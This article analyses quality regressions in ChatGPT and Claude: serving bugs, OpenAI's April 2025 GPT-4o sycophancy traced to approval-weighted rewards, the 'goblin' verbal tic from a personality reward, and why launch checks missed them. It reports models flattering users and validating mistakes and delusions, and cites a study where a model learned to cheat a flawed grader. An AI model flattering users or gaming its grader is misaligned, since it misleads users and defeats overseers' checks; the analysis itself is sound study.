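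Altman didn't explain what happened to messages while the router was down. Presumably ChatGPT sent hard questions to a fast model, because the opposite mistake would have made it slower rather than dumber. If, for example, the reasoning model gets 90% of hard questions right and the fast model 60%, sending them all to the fast model would lower accuracy on those questions by 30 points, even though neither model had changed and both would score the same as before in a test.

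Users in the Reddit session complained that GPT-5 worked less well than GPT-4o. It is unclear whether OpenAI first learned of the problem from such complaints or from its own monitoring. A company can catch this kind of failure quickly by tracking the share of messages that goes to each model, which should jump within minutes if the router breaks.

Altman also announced changes to the "decision boundary", the rule for deciding which messages need more thought. A poorly placed boundary sends some questions to the wrong model even when the router is running, and OpenAI could have measured this before launch by giving the router prompts of known difficulty. The outage can account for at most a day of complaints, and Altman gave no figures for how many were due to the boundary. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) suggested another reason for the disappointment: the company's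 leaders had kept raising expectations while the model was delayed.

OpenAI did make changes that would limit the harm from another router failure. Altman promised to show more clearly which model was answering and to make it easier to turn on thinking manually. VentureBeat reported that within about a week users could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", which let them bypass the router.

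### The shortened Extended setting

The accidental cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026 was harder to notice and lasted 25 days. It affected people who had chosen longer thinking settings, which OpenAI recommended for questions where depth and accuracy matter.

OpenAI didn't explain in its release notes how it discovered the mistake, but an employee wrote in an online discussion that outside users had pointed it out. Users had little evidence of it, because an answer produced with less thought still reads fluently and may be wrong only on the hardest questions. OpenAI also adjusts thinking times regularly, so a user who noticed faster replies could reasonably have assumed the change was deliberate.

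OpenAI's usual metrics may not have revealed the error either. The company had deliberately reduced thinking time in two other settings because users preferred faster responses, so the error might have looked like an improvement in a test that measured the same preference. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini snapshot less than a week after release because automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, but there is no reason to expect such an increase when a model thinks for less time.

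Testing the weights would again have missed the fault, because they hadn't changed. But this fault was probably the easiest of the three to catch before release. OpenAI could have run a fixed set of prompts at each setting before and after the change and counted the reasoning tokens the model used, without having to judge the quality of the answers.

Anthropic had similar trouble soon afterward, which suggests that such mistakes are easy to make. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change the company introduced on 26 March 2026 was meant to delete a model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the software to keep deleting it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several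 kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because it affected only sessions that had sat idle.

### What a fuller disclosure contains

Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem shows how much more OpenAI could have told its users. It covers three serving bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September.

One fault was a routing error. On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming ability to read much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended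 to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

Another Anthropic bug closely resembled OpenAI's 2024 bug. From 25 August, a speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in the middle of English answers. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

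The remaining bug was in the selection of tokens. Finding the most probable tokens is slow when a model is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. In the earlier example, losing "machine" would leave "device" at 98.2% and "mouse" at 1.8%. The error appeared only with some model configurations and some batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), so a prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

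| | OpenAI's gibberish, 2024 | OpenAI's router, 2025 | OpenAI's Extended setting, 2026 | Anthropic's three bugs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it began | Day only | Day only | Yes | Yes |
| Share of use affected | No | No | No | Yes, for the routing error |
| Technical cause | In one sentence | No | Side effect of another change | Yes, in detail |
| Why checks missed it | No | No | No | Yes |
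| Steps to limit or prevent a repeat | No | Manual choice of mode, clearer labels | No | New tests, some of them running continuously on live systems |

The row on why checks missed the fault is probably the most useful to outsiders, who can use it to judge whether the promised remedy fits the problem. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints surged on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Continuous tests on live systems are a sensible response to a fault like that, since a test before release would have been too early to catch it.

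The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. Anthropic wrote that it doesn't typically share as much detail as it did in the postmortem, which it published after weeks of complaints. It was also slower to fix its faults. The routing error ran for 30 days before Anthropic began to deploy a fix, while OpenAI dealt with the gibberish in hours, though gibberish is much easier to spot. Publishing a candid postmortem also didn't prevent new faults, as Claude Code had problems in spring 2026. Those came from changes to the product rather than the serving software, so they don't show that Anthropic's new serving tests had failed.

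### Later faults and explanations at OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI published a comparable report on Codex rather than ChatGPT, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). According to the report, the Codex team began investigating because of public complaints, even though its main product measures showed no immediate sign of trouble. The team tested each type of hardware separately, found that some older machines performed slightly worse, and removed them. It also found a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the random draw to tokens that fit a required format. The bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

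Separate tests for each type of hardware are close to the safeguard missing from the February 2024 write-up. Whether ChatGPT gets these tests is unknown. Tibo also announced a permanent team responsible for Codex's performance in real use.

OpenAI can give precise details about ordinary ChatGPT outages. After a shortage of computing capacity on 10 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported the start and end to the minute, a duration of about 105 minutes, and the steps its engineers had taken. Outages are easier to measure than faults that make the software pick wrong tokens, because a failed request leaves an error in the logs. With wrong tokens, the software still delivers a reply, and the logs may record a success.

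On 14 August 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Terra, a sibling of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, was intermittently returning incomplete or malformed responses or "unexpected content". The problem lasted about ten hours and affected both ChatGPT and the API, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), a copy of the status notice. The behavior was similar to that of February 2024, and OpenAI again dealt with it after it had reached users. The notice gave no cause, so outsiders can't tell whether a kernel also caused this fault.

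## How reward signals produced sycophancy and a habit of mentioning goblins

GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 came from its training, not from a fault in how OpenAI's computers ran it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". A year later, OpenAI traced another habit, the frequent mention of goblins, to training as well.

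### OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update

OpenAI published two explanations within days of each other. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had wanted to improve the model's default personality but had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A reply that pleases someone in the moment can serve them badly over several months. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

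In its second explanation, OpenAI said it had tried to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It had good reason to want this signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

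OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It didn't explain how fresher data could have contributed, what the primary signal measured or how heavily it weighted any of the signals.

The direct test would be to repeat the training without the thumbs signal and see whether the flattery disappeared, then do the same for each of the other changes. OpenAI didn't report doing this, although it could have run a rough version by comparing the many candidates its engineers had made for the update, which used slightly different training recipes. The company seems to have reached a firmer conclusion internally. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users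 liked.

The reward signal introduced in April can't fully explain ChatGPT's sycophancy, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. He and other executives had already received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

It is also unclear how new the signal was. In its first post, OpenAI described using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach its models, but in the second it presented them as an addition in this update. The company may have previously used the clicks differently, such as to select training examples. Neither post explains the sycophancy of the March version.

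### A worked example with two answers

Suppose the training software again adds up weighted scores, this time for two answers to the question about the cafe. The numbers are invented:

| Answer | Primary signal | User approval |
|---|---|---|
| Candid: few people would pay for soggy cereal | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering: the idea has potential | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and user approval a weight of $w$, the candid answer scores $0.8 + 0.4w$ and the flattering one $0.6 + 0.9w$. The flattering answer wins once

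$$w > \frac{0.8 - 0.6}{0.9 - 0.4} = 0.4$$

The numerator is how much higher the candid answer scores on the primary signal, and the denominator is how much higher the flattering answer scores on approval. Below 0.4, raising the approval weight only narrows the candid answer's lead in total reward. Above 0.4, training starts to push the model toward flattery. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so halving the primary weight has the same effect as doubling the approval weight.

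Suppose approval starts with a weight of 0.2 and OpenAI tests two changes separately. The first adds the thumbs signal and raises the approval weight to 0.35. The second adds a new signal, such as one for up-to-date knowledge, and cuts the primary weight from 1 to 0.7 to compensate. Both answers score the same on the new signal, so the totals below leave it out.

| Version | Primary weight | Approval weight | Ratio | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
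|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.880 | 0.780 |
| With the thumbs signal | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.940 | 0.915 |
| With a lower primary weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.640 | 0.600 |
| With both changes | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.735 |

The candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one after either change alone, but it scores lower when OpenAI combines them. In the separate tests, its lead shrinks from 0.100 to 0.025 with one change and 0.040 with the other, a warning sign that only someone measuring flattery would notice.

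Memory could have made sycophancy worse without any change to the signals' weights. If the model's memory includes a user's lifelong dream of owning a cafe, the model can tailor its praise, and the flattering answer's approval score might rise from 0.9 to 1.0. The threshold then falls from 0.4 to 0.33, and the thumbs signal alone is enough to change the result. This is one possible mechanism, but OpenAI didn't describe the actual one.

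The threshold also depends on the question. For a question with one right answer, such as a sum, a correct reply might score 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a reply that confirms the user's mistake scores 0.1 and 0.9. The flattering reply would then score higher overall only if approval had more than 2.25 times the weight of the primary signal. At the ratio of 0.50 in the last row of the table, training would favor flattery in the advice about the cafe but correct answers in arithmetic. A model can therefore become much more sycophantic while its scores in mathematics and programming hold steady or improve.

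### Why people's feedback favors agreement

The risk of sycophancy was well known by 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that one researcher warned of "sycophant models" as early as 2021. In 2022, Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy with test questions written by language models. They found that larger models tended to be more sycophantic, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

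In 2023, Sharma and colleagues studied five assistants, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with the human preference data that developers use in training. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers matching a user's stated view often got higher ratings, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

#### From a mild preference to a strong habit

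Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can turn a small bias in people's ratings into a large one in a model. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its usual form, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The most common method assumes that people choose answer A over answer B with probability

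$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards that the reward model learns to assign. Suppose people choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it 60% of the time. The agreeing answer's reward must then be higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

In the idealized version of reinforcement learning that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training multiplies the odds that a model agrees with a user's mistake by $e^{\beta(r_A - r_B)}$. Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards for agreeing and not agreeing, and $\beta$ is how hard training pushes toward high rewards and away from the original model. When raters prefer agreement by only 60 to 40 and $\beta = 5$, the odds rise by a factor of 7.6, so a model that used to agree with the mistake half the time agrees 88% of the time after training.

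If the model originally corrected the mistake 99% of the time, the same training raises its rate of agreement only from 1% to 7%. Training does the most damage where the model was undecided, so questions about business ideas and quarrels with relatives are probably more vulnerable than questions about arithmetic.

A few lopsided choices can outweigh many close ones, so the average reward may not favor agreement even when people prefer it in most comparisons. If people preferred agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average reward would slightly favor correction. Examples in which flattery is plainly terrible may therefore be especially valuable for training.

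#### How often the bias appears

To see how common the bias is in practice, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken user suggestion to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

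They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic when the reward model favored agreement, and less likely when it favored correction. This fits OpenAI's remark that user feedback can "sometimes" favor agreeable responses. The percentages don't apply to GPT-4o, since OpenAI's reward signals are private and the test covered only factual questions.

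Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest when the person who asks a question also rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to like seeing it confirmed. A hired rater may not share the mistake and has no pride at stake. This conjecture is particularly relevant to the April update because users who click the thumbs buttons are rating answers to their own questions. It is plausible, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test it. Thumbs ratings are also weak because the user has normally seen only one answer and can't compare the flattering reply with a candid one.

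An article in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues (2026), summarized by Wu and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that approval can conflict with a person's interests. The 11 models tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, those who received validating advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but they trusted the validating assistants more and preferred them. Many of these participants would presumably have given such advice a thumbs-up in ChatGPT.

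Training for warmth can also cause sycophancy without any signal from users. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. Error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks didn't fall. OpenAI had set out to improve GPT-4o's personality in April 2025, so some of the flattery may have come directly from the change in tone, though OpenAI didn't list this among the possible causes.

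People don't always want warmth, though. According to the same review, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) found that readers preferred less human-like answers in many settings. This may partly explain why people who had liked individual flattering replies grew tired of a model that flattered them constantly.

#### Whether better data would fix it

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no quantity of preference data can remove the bias. A choice between two answers doesn't show the reasons behind it, so choosing an answer because it agrees with you looks much the same as choosing it because it is better. Shapira and colleagues also trace the problem to people's preferences rather than to how reward models learn them, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. But the claim that no data could help seems too strong. Their reward models scored the correction higher on most questions,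 so people's choices contain some information about accuracy, and choices by raters with no stake in the answer might contain more.

Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the cafe example, it would be 0.035, the flattering answer's lead after both changes.

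Sycophantic answers are hard to detect reliably. An answer can endorse a belief through what it leaves out, and a model trained against a detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The detector also has to identify when the user is wrong, because a model that gives way to a user who is right isn't being sycophantic. Fanous and colleagues (2025) made this distinction in a test of GPT-4o and two rival models, separating changes of answer toward the truth from changes toward falsehood.

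### Goblins and the "Nerdy" personality

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to check ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

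The creatures usually appeared in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected phrases that users had reported, such as "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins". Gizmodo reported that some users had been noticing the habit for at least a year by the time OpenAI explained it in April 2026, so it may have begun before GPT-5.1.

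OpenAI didn't publish how often ChatGPT used the word "goblin". If the word was rare to begin with, it would still be rare at 2.75 times its earlier rate. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post, describes about an hour of trying to get GPT models to mention goblins in answers to single messages, without success. OpenAI wrote that the November numbers hadn't looked especially alarming.

After the launch of GPT-5.4, the company and its users noticed a larger increase, and OpenAI looked at who was getting the goblins. ChatGPT let people choose a personality for it, and each choice added instructions to the system prompt. The "Nerdy" personality told the model to be playful and to acknowledge and enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high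 as elsewhere:

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

This comparison doesn't show that training was responsible, because the Nerdy instructions themselves invite odd metaphors, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. But it counts against explanations that apply to every user equally, such as a guess quoted in the forum post that heavy training on programming problems had taught the model to associate bugs with curses.

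#### The audit of the rewards

The stronger evidence comes from an audit of the training. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. Because the task was the same, differences in what people like to talk about couldn't affect the result. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

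OpenAI didn't disclose how many datasets it checked or how large the score differences were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with the signal favoring the creatures in 16 of them. If mentioning goblins had no effect on the score, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 75 tries. That would be only moderately strong evidence, especially since OpenAI picked this signal from a larger set, but it fits well with the concentration of goblins in the Nerdy personality.

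The audit also can't show whether the signal favored the word itself. Answers with goblins may have been more playful, and the signal may have rewarded the playfulness. The effect on the model would be similar either way, because reinforcement learning makes the whole answer more likely, including the parts that didn't earn the reward.

Mother Jones wrote that human evaluators had ranked the playful responses highly, but OpenAI's post describes a reward signal without saying whether people or another model supplied the scores.

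### How the habit spread to other users

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet a third of goblin mentions appeared in answers without them. Some of those mentions must have been legitimate, such as in answers to questions about folklore. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if goblin mentions rose from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers, they might have risen from 0.02% to 0.06% of other answers.

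This can happen because all the personalities share the same weights. When training adjusts those weights so that the model is more likely to mention goblins under one set of instructions, it can also become more likely to mention them under another.

OpenAI also described a feedback loop that could reinforce the habit. The company reuses some answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the rewards have made goblins more common in those answers, more of the examples contain them, and a model trained on those examples mentions goblins more readily. When OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

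Training the next model on reused answers may have mattered more than the original reward. If OpenAI paired any of those answers with ordinary prompts, the next model learned directly to mention goblins outside the Nerdy personality, so the habit didn't have to spread from one set of instructions to another. OpenAI didn't say how it used those examples.

#### An outside test

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in small, openly available models. They generated answers that all contained the word "goblin", used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to imitate them, and then counted goblins in its answers to new questions under various system prompts. In one experiment they compared training under a persona, such as a competitive character, with training under no system prompt at all:

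| Training | Goblins under the persona used in training | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt first, then persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

(The persona figures in the row without persona training are for the same personas as in the other rows.)

A habit learned only under a persona hardly spread beyond it, including when the persona prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions. This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that mentions of goblins spread while it was training the Nerdy personality.

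The difference may come from the type of training, since OpenAI used rewards rather than imitation. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on programming problems with a flaw in the grading software. The model learned to cheat under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer. It cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and in 41.8% to 54.7% under three others, including one that explicitly forbade cheating. A habit learned from rewards can therefore spread widely to other prompts, although a prompt about an expert programmer may be closer to a model's normal behavior than one about a playful mentor. In their imitation experiments, habits generally spread further when the model's internal state under the training prompt was closer to its state with no system prompt.

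The last row of the table probably best matches ChatGPT's history over several models. Once a model has learned to mention goblins in ordinary answers, later training under a persona strengthens the habit everywhere. If reused examples had already put goblins into ChatGPT's ordinary answers, this would help explain why the increase was larger with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.1. But the experiment used much smaller models and training answers that always included a goblin, so it shows only that this process is possible.

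The same researchers contained the habit by adding a penalty for changes in how the model answers without a system prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", a common generic prompt, one of their models mentioned goblins in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. With the penalty, the figure fell to 4.5%, while the habit remained just as strong under the training prompt. If the method works on models as large as OpenAI's, a company could use something similar to keep one personality's quirks from spreading to others.

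### Why GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers. The company also removed the reward signal that favored them and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so that model had learned from those examples.

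GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions. Removing the personality reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 but couldn't change what GPT-5.5 had learned.

OpenAI's employees noticed the problem as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The company told the model in Codex's system prompt never to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo. This approach avoided restarting part of the training, which would presumably have been expensive and slow.

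Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) recounts that people found this line after the release in April, and that it attracted so much attention that OpenAI published its explanation. The explanation included a command that runs Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the goblin mentions back. OpenAI had therefore caught the fault in Codex before release, but it added an instruction to suppress the habit instead of removing it from the model.

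### How the two cases compare

| | Sycophancy, April 2025 | Goblins, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI wanted | Answers that helped users | A playful, nerdy style for those who chose it |
| What the reward favored | Answers that users liked | Answers with creature words, in most of the datasets checked |
| Where the reward applied | Apparently GPT-4o's answers in general | Only the Nerdy personality |
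| How far the behavior spread | Throughout ChatGPT's main model | Beyond the personality and into later models |
| Harm | Validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive acts | Mostly annoyance |
| How to detect it | Judge whether agreement or praise is justified | Search for the words |

Within about seven months, the same kind of cause had produced a different behavior. In both cases OpenAI rewarded something that usually accompanied what it wanted, and training produced too much of it. Giving less weight to users' approval might have prevented the flattery, but it would not have prevented the mentions of goblins, which came from a faulty reward that OpenAI had designed for a single personality.

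The goblin habit was far less harmful than the sycophancy and much easier to study. Wu and colleagues point out that counting phrases is enough to measure a verbal tic, while a test for sycophancy has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. Even with a word to search for, OpenAI took about four months after its first measurement in November to withdraw the Nerdy personality. If the reward had favored unjustified confidence instead, that habit might have spread in the same way, and counting words would not have revealed it.

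The investigation began after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, a problem closer to sycophancy than to mentioning goblins. OpenAI explained the goblins but did not say whether it had found the cause of the overfamiliarity.

The method OpenAI used for the goblins would also work for flattery. Before training begins, OpenAI could take pairs of candid and flattering answers to the same question and check which ones its combined reward signals score higher, much as Shapira and colleagues did with public reward models. OpenAI wrote that the goblin investigation had given its researchers new tools to audit a model's behavior, but it didn't say whether they would use them routinely on new reward signals.

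## How the April 2025 update passed review and was withdrawn

OpenAI put the flattering version of GPT-4o through its usual checks before releasing it. Engineers had made many candidates for the update, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. One of them, which staff called HH, then did best in a trial with users. Employees who tried HH by hand thought something was off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It finished withdrawing HH five days after the rollout began.

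### What the checks measured

OpenAI described its checks in the longer of its two posts on the episode. None of them tracked sycophancy.

| Check | What it measured | What it showed for HH | Could it stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, programming, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Results "generally looked good" | A low score could rule out a candidate |
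| Spot checks | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful and followed the Model Spec | Some testers thought it felt slightly off | Not by themselves |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI published no results | Yes, for the harms they covered |
| A/B test | Users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it | OpenAI stated no fixed rule, but the good result decided the launch |

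The offline evaluations included tests of behavior but missed the heavy flattery. A test can detect only behavior that its prompts elicit, and a model can become more sycophantic while its mathematics and programming scores hold steady. OpenAI later admitted that these evaluations had not been broad or deep enough.

The safety evaluations had a different gap, because the tests that could block a launch mostly covered people trying to misuse the model, such as someone seeking help with a crime. With sycophancy, the model itself harms a user who has no bad intentions. OpenAI had tests for some faults of this kind, including deception and invented facts, but used them mainly to track progress rather than to block a release. It reserved red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful behavior, for its most advanced models and for risky new products. HH was probably exempt from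 red teaming because OpenAI expected a "fairly subtle update", but the company didn't say.

OpenAI's models were already supposed to avoid sycophancy under its Model Spec, but the company had no test of whether a new model did. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work had not become part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that tests for sycophancy were in development, and that Anthropic had had one since 2022.

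A good test for sycophancy is hard to build. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reports that after the rollback, OpenAI's head of model behavior said the company was thinking about how to measure sycophancy in a more "objective" and scalable way. But a crude test might have been enough for HH. If the old version endorsed 20% of obviously bad business ideas and the new one endorsed 50%, testing about 36 ideas on each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula used earlier for laziness. These rates are invented, but a fault that users noticed within a weekend must have been large.

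### Why the A/B test looked good

The A/B test counted the same kind of thumbs ratings that OpenAI had added to the update's rewards, so a high score partly showed that the training had worked as designed. The side-by-side comparisons may also have overlapped with the training. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices.

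An average over all users also obscures harm to a few of them. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same share applied in April, a test group of 10,000 people would have included about seven such users. OpenAI didn't disclose the size of its test groups.

Suppose that 70% of users are satisfied with the old version, and that the new one is equally good for everyone except seven in every 10,000 users, who switch from satisfied to dissatisfied. The satisfaction rate falls by 0.07 percentage points. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.65 points, so the drop would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. OpenAI would need roughly 6.7 million people per group to detect it reliably.

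Even that assumes that people who are being harmed give bad ratings. Someone whose delusion ChatGPT confirms may be delighted and come back every day, which would improve the new version's test results. Testing on more people would only make those misleading results look more certain.

Counting the harm directly would have been much more efficient. If the new version doubled the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania, from 0.07% to 0.14%, a test with about 34,000 people per group could have detected the change. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, so it could easily have run a test of that size. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

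HH flattered ordinary users too, so rare harm can't be the whole explanation. The average may also have hidden how strongly people felt. If 60% of users slightly preferred the new version, 25% didn't care and 15% strongly disliked it, the new version would win the comparison by four to one and still annoy 75 million people. The trial may also have been too short for people to tire of the flattery, but OpenAI didn't say how long it lasted.

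### Two accounts of the launch decision

According to OpenAI's account, published on 2 May 2025, some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. The company weighed these subjective impressions against good test results and decided to launch because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it described as "the wrong call".

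That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH too readily kept conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Whether the accounts conflict depends on what "wasn't explicitly flagged" means. If it means that no tester raised sycophancy, it is hard to reconcile with a Slack channel about sycophancy. But it could also mean that OpenAI hadn't told its testers to look for sycophancy, which is how *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the episode, describes what happened. In that case, both accounts can be true. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

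Executives can do little about a feeling that a model is off except delay it, but in response to a warning about sycophancy, somebody at OpenAI could have tested for it in an afternoon.

OpenAI wrote its account within a week of the events and had access to all the records, but it had a reason to make the warning sound vague. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymously, after the episode had become notorious, and people tend to remember their warnings as clearer than they were. The messages in the Slack channel could settle how clear the warning was, but neither account quotes them. The Times version seems more likely, because several people supplied the details and OpenAI's careful wording doesn't really deny them.

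The accounts also differ on the order of events. OpenAI's post lists spot checks before the A/B test, but the Times reports that HH had already won the A/B test when the Model Behavior team objected to it.

In both accounts, users' response outweighed the testers' doubts. The Times, citing four employees, adds that users were more likely to return to HH daily. The share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure on the grounds that people return to a product that is useful to them. That is often true, but people also return to a product that flatters them, and the measure doesn't separate the two. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* goes further and reports that management approved HH to prioritize engagement. The Times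 is more cautious. It reports that users preferred HH's answers and came back more often, but doesn't say which mattered more.

#### Whether the decision was reasonable at the time

A defender of the launch could say that testers often find a new model strange just because it is new. If OpenAI held back every update that felt off to someone, it might release very few.

To test this defense with invented numbers, suppose that 10 out of 100 updates are seriously sycophantic, and that testers object to 8 of those 10 and to 27 of the 90 sound ones. An update they object to then has an 8 in 35 chance, or 23%, of being sycophantic, so most of their objections are wrong, as the defender says.

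If users like 90% of sycophantic updates and 70% of sound ones, a good A/B result raises the chance that the update is sycophantic to 28%. The result should have made OpenAI slightly more worried about sycophancy, because users are more likely to like a flattering model. OpenAI instead treated it as a reason to discount the objection.

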